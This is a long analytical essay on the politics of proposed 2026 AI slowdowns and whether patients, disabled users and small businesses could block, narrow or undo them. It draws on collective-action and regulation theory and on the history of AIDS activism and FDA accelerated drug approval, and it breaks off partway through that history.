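# Could the people who benefit from AI block a slowdown? Patients, disabled users and small businesses in the politics of AI restrictions

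## Proposals to slow AI and the people who depend on it

An AI slowdown is any policy intended to slow AI development, from a short mandatory wait to an open-ended halt. For a long time, its supporters were mostly researchers and activists who feared that AI systems would escape human control. In 2026 the idea entered mainstream politics. The heads of the largest AI companies asked for limits on their own work, members of Congress wrote bills, and President Trump resisted nearly all of these efforts.

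Most of the public argument about slowing AI concerns the size of the danger and whether China would slow down too. But people who use AI or hope for help from it would also lose something in a slowdown, such as patients waiting for a treatment, blind people whose phones describe a room aloud, and shop owners who do their books with a chatbot. These people vote, and some have organisations that lobby and sue. Whether they could stop a slowdown, narrow it or undo it later depends first on what a given proposal would restrict, and the proposals under discussion in late 2026 restrict quite different things.

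### The proposals

The mildest proposal came from inside the industry. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", as The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported. (Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.) The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) described the wording as careful and slightly vague, which may have helped the letter attract signatures. Two days later it had more than 1,200, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

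Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlines legislation. It proposes risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a government power to hold back models whose safety measures lag behind their abilities. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

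The speed limit that drew the headlines is a waiting period, which Amodei suggests could last perhaps 60 to 90 days and be lengthened by a government agency. During that time, a company could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve its future models, but the clause would not stop it from releasing the new model to customers. The public would notice the slowdown only later, when the next generation of models arrived behind schedule.

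The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that if the wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). These figures are medians of very wide distributions. Lifland thinks the wait would help but is far too short, and would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits it would forgo. Anthropic has meanwhile begun a 14-day version of the wait on its own, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

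Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York targeted data centers instead, the warehouses of computers where companies train new models and run the ones customers already use. In March 2026 they introduced a bill to ban new construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. Their demands go well beyond safety. Under the terms in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), new or upgraded data centers must not raise household electricity bills, local people must be able to approve or reject them, and builders must use union labour.

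One forecaster put the bill's chance of passing at "less than zero", but local campaigns against data centers have had some success. Howell Township in Michigan, which has about 8,000 people, adopted a six-month moratorium in November 2025 after a planning meeting that ran past two in the morning, and the developer later withdrew. Understanding AI cites a count of more than 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition. However, the residents who won these fights mostly worried about water, power bills and the countryside, and a developer who loses in one town can try the next.

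The most sweeping proposals would prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across domains. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, collected over 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas turned the idea into the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release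 Summary* from Sanders's office calls "the corporate death penalty". A British member of parliament has introduced a bill with a similar aim, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of that type very rarely become law.

At the launch, Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of the "medical breakthroughs" to come, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Amodei opened both essays with illness, describing a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later and an early cancer that medicine could not have treated fifty years ago. The people who want to slow AI thus already seem to write and speak with patients in mind.

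### The government's response

In January 2025 Trump told officials to end the Biden administration's measures on advanced AI, and that July a White House plan described AI as a race for global dominance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. He partly shifted course in June 2026 with an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme. Companies can show the government a frontier model for 30 days before its public release so that officials can look for cybersecurity threats, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. PPC Land reports that Trump put off signing it after pushback from industry and from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises him on technology.

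The autumn's appeals for a slowdown did not persuade Trump or Sacks. Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks treated the alarm as a political manoeuvre by the biggest companies and suggested that someone had orchestrated a researcher's much-publicised resignation from Anthropic. On September 29 the White House responded with a one-page accord in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia promised to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed it and called it only a start, while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

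Sacks called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning that large companies shape rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. He wrote that its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and are unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses now use. VandeHei and Allen (2026), who quote him in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add that safety advocates also worry about small models, because users can download and alter them. Amodei's outline covers only companies at or near the frontier, so if legislators kept to it, most of the firms Sacks has in mind would never have to file a risk assessment. His objection is stronger against a broader law. Either way, a presidential adviser is already making a small-business argument against a slowdown.

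Congress had passed nothing by early December. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) judged a federal consensus almost unimaginable in 2026, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) points out that Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. That improves the odds of a hearing for bills like Casar's, though Trump could still veto them.

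### Beneficiaries and feasibility

A beneficiary constituency is a group of people who gain from a technology and can act politically to defend or obtain that gain. Many people who would gain can't act politically, so the definition excludes them. Someone who will fall ill in 2035 with a disease that AI might by then have cured has a lot at stake in a slowdown, but doesn't know it and won't write to a senator. The definition also excludes companies. An AI developer may want the same thing as its customers, and may pay for a campaign in their name, but its interest is in selling the technology.

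Current beneficiaries use AI and would lose it under a restriction, while prospective beneficiaries hope for a gain, such as a cure, that a restriction would delay. One person can be both, such as a patient who asks a chatbot to explain test results and hopes AI will speed up the search for a drug.

A group can fail to stop a law and still get most of what it wants, so political feasibility here means three things: adoption (whether a government enacts the restriction), scope (how much the restriction covers) and durability (whether it survives once in force). Recent American policy has an example of each. The Sanders and Casar bill faces long odds of adoption. Trump's executive order lost scope when its review period was cut by two thirds between draft and signature. PPC Land describes pressure from industry and an adviser in that case, and its account does not mention patients or other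 users. The Biden administration's measures took effect but failed on durability, because Trump ordered their end three days after taking office. When a constituency loses on adoption but wins on scope, it usually does so through an exemption, a provision that lets a named use or group carry on under a restriction.

### What each restriction would take away

The proposals above fall into four kinds of restriction. A frontier pause halts or delays the training or release of models stronger than today's but leaves existing products available. A mandatory wait before release holds back each finished model for a set time. No current bill proposes exactly this; the closest are the 90-day review that Trump declined to sign and the federal approval that Sanders and Casar would require, which has no fixed length. A data center moratorium stops new construction. A deployment restriction limits or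 bans a use of AI that is already available or ready for sale.

The entries below are deductions from those definitions. Nobody has measured the losses.

| Restriction | Patients | Disabled users | Small businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier pause | Treatments that stronger models might have helped to find; years from now, if at all | Better captioning, image description and speech tools; from the date of the next model that does not appear | More capable or cheaper software; from the same date |
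| Mandatory wait before release | The same treatments, later by roughly the length of the wait | Each new improvement, weeks or months late | Each new model, weeks or months late |
| Data center moratorium | Nothing at first; slower research once computing power runs short | Nothing at first; later, perhaps higher prices or tighter limits on tools in daily use | The same, and sooner for firms that pay by the amount they use |
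| Deployment restriction | An AI service that is part of their care; on the day the rule takes effect | A tool they rely on; on the day the rule takes effect | Software at work in the business, plus the cost of replacing it; on the day the rule takes effect |

A frontier pause removes no existing product. The losses fall almost entirely on prospective beneficiaries, who would have to defend something they have never had and that might not have arrived even without the pause. A deployment restriction takes away something people already have, on a known date. The table suggests that if beneficiaries ever become a serious obstacle to AI restrictions, they will first oppose those in the bottom row. This inference is based only on who loses what. How strongly people respond to each kind of loss is a separate question, on which there is some evidence from polls and from users who lost access.

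How much people stand to lose depends heavily on the length of the delay. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Lifland expects the 60 to 90 day waiting period to delay the automation of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Amodei is right and the waiting period delayed cures by the same amount, they would take roughly 3 to 8 percent longer to arrive. That would be a small loss for most patients but a terrible one for those who would die in the interval. The "many years" of slowdown that Lifland considers necessary to make the risk very small would be a much more serious loss for all of them.

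The data center moratorium fits the pattern least well. Data centers both train new models and run existing ones, so a long ban could raise prices and tighten usage limits for current users even if no product were withdrawn. These effects would take time to appear, and users would find it hard to trace them to the ban because they would see only the company's decision to tighten limits.

A bill's title doesn't settle which row it belongs in, either. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act sounds like a measure against future systems, but *Reason*'s *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that it would also forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. One of these is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which the sponsors' own press release said in September that today's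 models can automate. The act would therefore ban models that people now use. *Reason* is a libertarian magazine unsympathetic to the bill, but its argument rests on the sponsors' words and looks sound, though a new department might read the clause more narrowly. On *Reason*'s reading, the act would be a deployment restriction as well as a pause, and its opponents would include people who already benefit from AI.

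People can also lose an existing product without any slowdown law. In the summer of 2026, export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, and OpenAI had to postpone GPT-5.6's general release and divide access to it into limited tiers once officials had decided that it was about as capable, according to Fortune. OpenAI's customers had to wait for a new model, but people who relied on Fable 5 temporarily lost one they were already using, which a frontier pause would have left available.

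## When people who benefit from a technology organise

Many AI users would lose a little from a slowdown, and a few people would lose a great deal. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that in such cases the smaller group usually has more political influence, even in a democracy. Most later theories of interest groups build on or challenge his argument.

### Why large groups stay quiet

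Lobbying produces what economists call a collective good, which everyone in the group gets if anyone does. If protests bring back a banned app, users who stayed at home get it back too. A self-interested user will therefore weigh the time and effort of protesting against only their own share of the gain. In Olson's notation, slightly simplified, a member will pay for the whole campaign only if F × V > C, where V is the value of success to the group, F is the member's fraction of that value and C is the cost of the campaign.

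Few people can buy a political result outright. They can only improve its chances, and sometimes they get something for themselves by taking part. Allowing for both, a person will act when

p × B + R > C

Here B is the person's own stake in the outcome, p is how much their effort raises the chance of success, R is any private reward that goes only to those who take part, and C is the time and money they spend taking part.

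Suppose one restriction makes a general chatbot slightly worse for 20 million people, and another bans a specialised tool that 500 people depend on. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Chatbot users | Specialist users |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 20,000,000 | 500 |
| Loss per person | $50 | $40,000 |
| Total loss | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Chance that one more person's effort changes the outcome | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
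| Expected gain from acting | far less than a cent | $400 |
| Cost of acting | $200 | $200 |

A specialist user can expect to gain twice what acting costs. Each new participant makes less difference than the last, so recruitment should stop once that difference falls to 1 in 200, where the expected gain is $200, no more than the cost of acting. By then the specialist users have a lobby, while the chatbot users have none, although together they lose 50 times as much. Each chatbot user has little chance of changing the outcome, but wouldn't act even if certain to win, because acting costs four times what the restriction does.

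Olson gives three reasons why larger groups do worse at securing shared benefits. Each member's share of the gain shrinks, it becomes less likely that a few members will gain enough to provide the benefit for everyone, and the cost of organising rises. In what he calls a "privileged" group, a single member has enough at stake to pay for everything. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether any one member helps. Businesses often belong to small groups. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Consumers and taxpayers, among the largest groups in the country, had no comparable organisations when Olson wrote. He also argues that loyalty is not enough to solve the problem, because no major modern state has managed to fund itself through voluntary contributions, even with patriotism to draw on.

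Large groups can still organise if R, the benefit reserved for members, is big enough. In the 1910s, American farmers who joined their county Farm Bureau got priority access to the government's agricultural adviser, while those who didn't join were served last or not at all. By 1921 the national federation had 466,000 members and was becoming a powerful lobby. An association of chatbot users could recruit in the same way by giving members discounts worth $210, then lobby on an issue that few of them would have given up an evening for.

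The exception is actions such as voting or signing a petition, which Olson observes often take so little effort that people don't consider whether they are worthwhile. A petition with a million names may therefore include very few people who would travel to a hearing, and a legislator who knows this will discount it.

Very large stakes can also give people in a large group a reason to organise. In a footnote on utopian movements, Olson allows that a tiny improvement in the odds of an enormous benefit can be worth a real sacrifice, even to one member of a huge group, though he doubts that this is the best way to understand such movements. The point seems to apply more naturally to illness. If a dying patient values a cure at $5 million (an invented figure) and joining a campaign raises the chance of getting it by 1 in 10,000, then joining is worth $500. The same reasoning applies equally to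 people who think AI may kill everyone, which may be one reason the campaign for a slowdown has committed activists even though its benefit is diffuse.

However, the $500 figure rests on the assumption that the patient would get the cure if the restriction were lifted. That may be nearly true of a finished drug awaiting approval. Under a frontier pause, the value of joining also depends on the chance that a stronger model would have produced the cure in time. If that chance is 1 in 100, the value falls to $5. So people who might benefit from future AI can have more at stake than anyone else and still have little reason to act.

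### Who pays and who gains

Whether a group wins also depends on who opposes it. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall heavily on a few people or lightly on many. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he first explored the idea in an earlier book, *Political Organizations*. He developed it further after sending students into government agencies in the late 1970s to test economic theories of regulation he thought misguided, chiefly the theory that industries "capture" their regulators.

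| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated costs | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight each other | Entrepreneurial politics: a few organised losers resist, and someone has to rouse the public against them |
| Diffuse costs | Client politics: the winners lobby and hardly anyone resists | Majoritarian politics: neither side organises much, and general opinion counts for more |

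Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001) gives river and harbour projects as a typical case of client politics, and closing loopholes as a typical case of entrepreneurial politics.

A robotaxi ban fits fairly easily into interest-group politics, because it would protect drivers' incomes and take away a service that some disabled passengers rely on. A town's data center moratorium fits there too, since it sets residents against a developer. AI users elsewhere also lose a little, but they don't take part in the dispute. A national moratorium spreads its benefits more widely, which brings it closer to entrepreneurial politics, although the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would also give construction unions a concentrated benefit by requiring union labour.

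A frontier pause is harder to classify. Its intended benefit, a lower risk of disaster, is extremely diffuse. Its costs are diffuse for ordinary users, which suggests majoritarian politics, but concentrated for the handful of companies that train frontier models, which suggests entrepreneurial politics. In 2026 the heads of several of those companies were asking for limits, so the organised resistance that the scheme predicts was divided. David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture amounts to a claim that the effort is client politics, with the large laboratories as the clients, so the classification is itself part of the political dispute.

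Wilson's scheme also helps explain how durable a pause might be. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, calls the scheme "marginalist" because it classifies a change in policy by how that change spreads costs and benefits. Repealing a policy is also a change, so it can belong to a different type from adopting it. Ending a frontier pause would give a concentrated gain to any company ready to train a stronger model and spread a small added risk over everyone else. This is client politics, the type in which the winners meet the least resistance. A pause adopted because of public alarm could therefore be quite easy to undo once the alarm faded, even if no patient or disabled user campaigned against it.

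### How a benefit creates its defenders

Olson and Wilson mostly take groups and their interests as given, while research on policy feedback studies how policies change them. In *When Effect Becomes Cause*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (1993) distinguishes two ways this happens. Policies give people resources and incentives, and they give people information about what government does for them or to them. American Civil War pensions worked in the first way, as veterans organised to demand better pensions after Congress had begun to make them more generous. Gaps in health cover for older people likewise allowed AARP, the American lobby for the retired, to sell them insurance, which gave people a private reason to join.

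The clearest evidence about ordinary citizens concerns Social Security, the US public pension. Andrea Louise Campbell (2012) recounts in *Policy Makes Mass Politics* how older Americans went from being the least politically active age group to the most active. The pension gave them money, and free time by making retirement possible. Because their welfare now visibly depended on a government programme, they took more interest in politics and had more confidence that they could affect it. The pension also gave them a shared identity as pensioners, which interest groups could use to mobilise them. The effect was strongest among poorer pensioners, who depended most on the payments. Older people used their new political strength to fight threats to the programme.

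Benefits can also discourage people from taking part in politics. Campbell reports that this happened with welfare payments to poor families. The sums were small, and caseworkers' decisions could seem arbitrary. Recipients came to distrust government in general and participated even less than their low incomes would predict.

An AI tool can save its users time and money, as a pension does, and people can come to organise their days around it. But the tool comes from a company, so people don't learn from using it that their welfare depends on a legislature. They would learn this on the day a deployment ban took effect, but might never learn it from the gradual harm of a data center moratorium. Drawing on the political scientist Douglas Arnold, Pierson explains that voters punish a politician only if they notice an outcome and can trace it to a government decision and then to someone responsible.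 Producers can see how a tariff affects their profits, but consumers who see a high price in a shop rarely think of trade policy. Delays make the link harder to trace, so politicians prefer policies whose benefits come early and whose harms come late. The harms of Amodei's proposed wait would also come late, whatever the reason for its design.

Psychologists use the term loss aversion for the tendency to mind a loss more than one would have valued an equal gain. In politics it should make people fight harder to keep a benefit than to obtain one, and the pensioners' record fits. But the record doesn't show that loss aversion is the cause, because people who already receive a benefit also tend to know what it is worth and to have a group that speaks for them, and many have made plans they can't reverse. Pierson compares Ronald Reagan, who could not restructure American public pensions, with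 Margaret Thatcher, who shifted British provision substantially towards private schemes. The American system was mature, so workers were already paying for retired people's pensions, and a move to private accounts would have made them pay for their own as well. Britain's earnings-related scheme had not reached that stage. On this account, people would have sound practical reasons to defend what they have even if losses and gains felt the same.

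The welfare recipients are a useful test of both explanations because they too had something to lose, yet their experience made them less active. People seem to defend a benefit strongly when they have the means to resist and some belief that resistance works. The pension comparison also suggests that the timing of AI restrictions matters. A government that bans a use in its first year will face users who have changed little about their lives. If it waits ten years, some of them may have built a business on that use or given up the alternative.

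New restrictions can also lead their opponents to organise, even if they passed easily because those opponents were unorganised. Pierson cites the political scientist David Vogel's work on the American regulations of the late 1960s and early 1970s, many of which applied across industries. Executives who had thought in terms of their own trade discovered a common interest, and they formed or revived general business lobbies such as the Business Roundtable.

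### When a regulator stops waiting

Legislatures leave many restrictions to an agency that must approve each product. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do this for advanced AI. Daniel Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) models such an agency, with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as the main example. The agency wants to protect its reputation for keeping people safe. It can't repair that reputation by recalling a dangerous drug, because observers will already have concluded that approving it was a bad decision. It can always wait and learn more, but patients, companies and politicians put pressure on it to decide sooner.

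In the model, the agency watches harm accumulate in trials. By time t the observed harm is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the drug's true danger, z(t) is random noise and σ is the size of the noise. The agency starts with a rough idea of μ and revises it as results come in. Its remaining uncertainty is

S(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

where s is the uncertainty at the start. If s and σ² are both 1, S falls from 1 to 0.5 in the first period but only from 0.25 to 0.2 in the fourth. Each further period of waiting teaches the agency less.

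The agency approves the drug as soon as its estimate of the danger falls to a bar, which Carpenter derives as

η(t) = δA − [S(t)² / 2σ²] × F″

A is the political payoff from approval. Multiplying it by δ, the agency's discount rate, converts this one-off payoff into a figure comparable with continuing harm. The rest of the expression is the value of waiting, where F″ measures how sharply the value of the agency's position curves as its estimate of the danger changes. Early on, uncertainty is high and the bar is strict, so the agency will hold back a drug that already looks worth approving because another month of data might change its mind. As uncertainty shrinks, the bar rises towards δA, making approval easier. Anything that increases A raises the bar at every point and shortens the expected wait for the drugs that do win approval. Some drugs never meet the bar, so the agency can in effect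 reject them without issuing a refusal.

Beneficiaries affect the payoff, A, which grows with the number of people who have the disease, the number of citizens per patient who will press the agency, and the company's political influence. But Carpenter counts only patients for whom no existing drug works, assuming that people who already have a tolerable treatment stop pressing for another. Suppose that 100,000 people have a disease and a new drug would cure half of them. If it is the first drug, 50,000 patients count towards the payoff. If an earlier drug already cures 60 percent, only half of the remaining 40,000 count, which is 20,000. The payoff falls further if the agency expects to receive other good drugs soon. Carpenter's statistical work on FDA decisions is consistent with this model, since it found faster reviews for diseases with richer patient organisations and more media coverage.

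If AI users behave like Carpenter's patients, most of them would put little pressure on a regulator that held back a new frontier model. They would still have last year's model and would expect a rival company to release another soon. The pressure would come from people whose needs no current model meets, such as a blind user whose tools fail at a particular task.

The comparison with drugs has limits. Approval might be easier to reverse for AI, because an agency could order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own computers, though this would not work for a model that users had already downloaded. A more serious limit is that the model of drug approval assumes danger shows up gradually, as harm in trials. If an AI system behaved well in every test and then caused a catastrophe, the agency would have no early harm to learn from, and waiting for more test results would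 not help much.

### Seven conditions

Together these theories suggest seven things to look for in any dispute between a restriction and the people it would hurt.

| Condition | What to look for | Why it should matter |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How much health, income or independence each person would lose | It raises the personal stake, B |
| Urgency | How soon the loss comes, and whether later relief could make it good | Delay itself does the damage |
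| Shared identity | Whether those affected know one another and think of themselves as a group | They can share news, and they notice who helps |
| Existing organisation | A charity, association or network formed earlier for some other purpose | Someone has already paid the cost of starting it |
| A clear culprit | One law, agency or official to whom people can trace the loss | They know whom to press |
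| No substitute | Whether another product, treatment or older model would do | People with a tolerable alternative tend to stop pressing |
| No equally concentrated opponent | Whether another organised group gains from the restriction | A lobby is strongest when it is alone |

Urgency has the weakest theoretical support. None of these theories includes a deadline for the beneficiary, but a patient with a year to live gets nothing from a victory in two years' time. Opponents matter in Olson's account of business. A single industry often wins a tariff or a tax loophole because nobody else has organised on the question, but business as a whole failed to stop progressive taxation and the growth of welfare programmes, where organised labour and other large groups opposed it.

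The main objection to such a list is that it predicts too little. Organisers and journalists partly create the stakes by telling people that they have lost something, who took it and who else is in the same position. The theories themselves partly support this objection. The payoff in Carpenter's model depends heavily on how many citizens will press the agency for each patient, which Carpenter takes as given. The identity that helped to make pensioners powerful came partly from the groups that mobilised them. Pierson doubts that anyone will find a sweeping theory that links a few types of policy to definite political outcomes, because any one policy has several politically relevant features and their effects depend on parties and institutions. A frontier pause, for example, fits at least two of Wilson's types.

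The seven conditions can't predict a particular vote, and the objection is correct on that point. But the facts of each case limit what organisers can do. A skilled campaigner can explain to chatbot users that a law has made their software worse, but each user will still have only $50 at stake. A campaign can publicise deaths, lost jobs or the absence of any other treatment, but it can't easily invent them. Pierson himself recommends middle-range theories that allow for context, and a list of conditions to compare across cases is a modest example.

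The greater danger is circular reasoning, in which anyone who protests is assumed to have had a severe loss and anyone who stays silent a mild one. Olson avoided a similar problem by refusing to define "small" groups as those that succeed in organising, which would have made his theory impossible to disprove. Here, severity has to be judged by medical or financial facts rather than the size of a protest, and the availability of a substitute by whether one was on sale. A severe, easily traced loss that produced no campaign would then count against the list, as would a powerful movement to defend something people could easily replace.

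## How patients sped up drug approval

Americans with AIDS in the late 1980s met nearly all of these conditions. Most could expect to die within a few years, no treatment on sale would save them, many already belonged to gay organisations, and a single agency, the FDA, controlled access to the drugs they wanted. Between 1987 and 1992 the FDA changed its rules several times to get experimental drugs to patients sooner. AIDS activists usually get the credit and probably deserve much of it, but the White House and the drug industry also wanted faster approval.

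### The usual route

Since 1962, US law has required companies to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe, normally through three phases of human testing. According to FDA's *Investigational New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations* (1988), researchers in phase 1 give the drug to 10 to 50 people to see how well they tolerate it. In phase 2 they test whether it works in 50 to 200 patients, and in phase 3 they confirm the result in 200 to 1,000 or more. Of 174 new compounds that entered testing between 1976 and 1978, a third reached phase 3 and a fifth reached the market. The process took eight years on average, longer than most people with AIDS could expect to live.

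A trial that measures survival can show that a drug saves lives only if enough patients die in the comparison group, who take a placebo, or dummy pill. In *Impure Science*, the sociologist Steven Epstein (1996) describes how patients who had joined trials to get treatment responded when they understood this. Some opened their capsules and tasted them to find out which they had been given, since the drug was bitter and the placebo sweet. Others pooled their pills so that nobody would be taking only placebo. Both practices threatened to make the results useless.

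### AZT

AZT began as a cancer drug in the 1960s and failed. In 1985 government researchers found that it stopped the AIDS virus from copying itself in a test tube. In a six-week phase 1 trial that followed, the drug held back the virus in 15 of 19 patients. In May 1986 John James, a former computer programmer who edited the newsletter *AIDS Treatment News*, told readers that an effective treatment already existed and that their doctors might be able to get it in about two years.

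James calculated how that delay affected deaths from AIDS, which were doubling every year. At any point, about half of all deaths so far had occurred in the latest year and a quarter in the year before. If a drug that worked took two years to reach patients, three-quarters of the deaths in the whole epidemic could have been prevented without the delay. His calculation assumed that the drug would stop the deaths as soon as it arrived, which AZT did not do, but it gave patients a reason to study clinical trials as closely as they had studied discrimination law.

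In the phase 2 trial, 145 patients took AZT and 137 took a placebo. By September 1986, 19 people in the placebo group and one in the AZT group had died. The trial's monitoring board concluded that continuing would be unethical, and the manufacturer, Burroughs Wellcome, began to supply the drug free to some patients outside the trial. The FDA reviewed AZT in 107 days and approved it in March 1987 without a phase 3 trial, only two years after the first human tests.

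Protest had little to do with AZT's fast approval. ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, formed in New York only in early 1987, and a trial with 19 deaths on placebo and one on AZT would have impressed almost any regulator. But approving the drug so quickly carried risks. About a fifth of patients on AZT had needed blood transfusions, and because the trial had ended early, nobody knew what the drug did over several years. Itzhak Brook, the chairman of the FDA's advisory committee, cast the only vote against approval. He worried that people with mild symptoms or none would start taking it too.

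### From protest to new rules

ACCC's *Policy Questions Continue to Surround Treatment IND* reports that four thousand people received AZT before its approval. Twenty thousand patients had earlier taken the heart drug nifedipine before the FDA approved it, but such arrangements were informal, according to FDA (2009). In May 1987 the agency formalized them in a rule known as the treatment IND. (An IND, or investigational new drug application, is what a company files before it can test a drug on people.) The rule let companies supply an unapproved drug to seriously ill patients who had no comparable alternative. FDA's *Treatment IND* adds that there had to be preliminary evidence that the drug worked, that the main trials had to be well under way, and that the patients had to be ineligible for those trials.

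Activists thought the rule just formalized what the FDA already did. By October 1988 the agency had released seven therapies, for cancer and Parkinson's disease as well as AIDS. Meanwhile, at least ten American "buyers clubs" were importing unapproved treatments and selling them cheaply to patients, and the FDA could hardly prosecute dying people for using them. In July 1988 its commissioner, Frank Young, told a hostile audience in Boston that patients could import small quantities for their own use, which led one federal AIDS official to suggest that Young had gone "temporarily insane".

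On October 11, 1988, more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, and police arrested about 200 of them. Some protesters lay on the ground under cardboard tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo". ACT UP's New York chapter had prepared a 35-page handbook on drug regulation for its members. The protesters demanded that patients get drugs as soon as phase 1 trials had shown them to be safe, that researchers stop using placebos, and that trials admit women, drug users and people of colour. When activists met FDA officials two weeks later, they presented about five priorities rather than forty demands.

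Ten days after the protest, the FDA published new procedures for drugs against life-threatening and severely debilitating illnesses. Work on them had begun before the protest, as Vice President George Bush had asked for them on August 3 and Young had sent a draft to the health department on August 24. The demonstrators may have helped prompt that work, since they had been campaigning for more than a year and the FDA consulted AIDS groups while it wrote the rule.

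The 1988 procedures copied the FDA's handling of AZT. The FDA would meet a company early to help design phase 2 trials that could settle whether the drug worked, and could then approve it without phase 3. It would also weigh a drug's risks against the severity of the disease and the lack of alternatives. The standard of proof fell less than some patients had hoped. Pink Sheet's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Requires Replication of Phase II Findings* (1988) reported that the agency would still normally want a second study to confirm the first.

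Access to experimental drugs outside trials remained a problem. Ellen Cooper, who ran the FDA's antiviral drug division, argued that if anyone could get an experimental drug, nobody would join a trial and doctors would never learn which drugs worked. Martin Delaney of Project Inform, a San Francisco treatment group, replied that forcing people into trials was already ruining the trials, because desperate participants cheated, took other drugs in secret and dropped out. He argued that if patients could get the drug elsewhere, those who still volunteered would be more likely to follow the rules.

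This argument helped persuade Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's AIDS research. In June 1989 he endorsed a "parallel track", an idea that Jim Eigo and other New York activists had developed. People who could not join a trial would receive the experimental drug free after phase 1, while phase 2 continued. About 16,000 people took the antiviral drug ddI this way. Regulators kept some protection for the trials. Pink Sheet's *Parallel Track Policy Statement and Accompanying Clinical Hold Reg Move to OMB* described accompanying rules that let the FDA order a company to stop distributing a drug outside its controlled studies, presumably including when wider access was harming those studies.

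### Approval on a marker

None of these changes settled what a trial had to measure. By 1990 AIDS patients were living longer, so a trial that counted deaths could take years. Activists wanted the FDA to accept a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The obvious candidate was the CD4 count, which measures a type of immune cell that HIV destroys. Doctors already judged heart drugs in a similar way, by their effect on blood pressure and cholesterol.

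Surrogate measures can mislead, as researchers had recently found with drugs that corrected irregular heartbeats, the accepted marker, but made patients more likely to die. The FDA's advisers still accepted CD4 counts as a surrogate in February 1991, and that July they recommended ddI by five votes to two. The deciding evidence came from a study in which patients who switched from AZT to ddI had gained about 15 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre after eight weeks, while those who stayed on AZT continued to lose them.

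The evidence for ddC, a related drug, was weaker. A trial with 56 patients, six dosing schemes and no control group had shown a large rise in CD4 counts when people took ddC with AZT. By late 1991, as many as 10,000 Americans may have been taking bootleg ddC from the buyers clubs. The committee voted eight to three in April 1992 to recommend approving the combination, and the FDA approved it in June.

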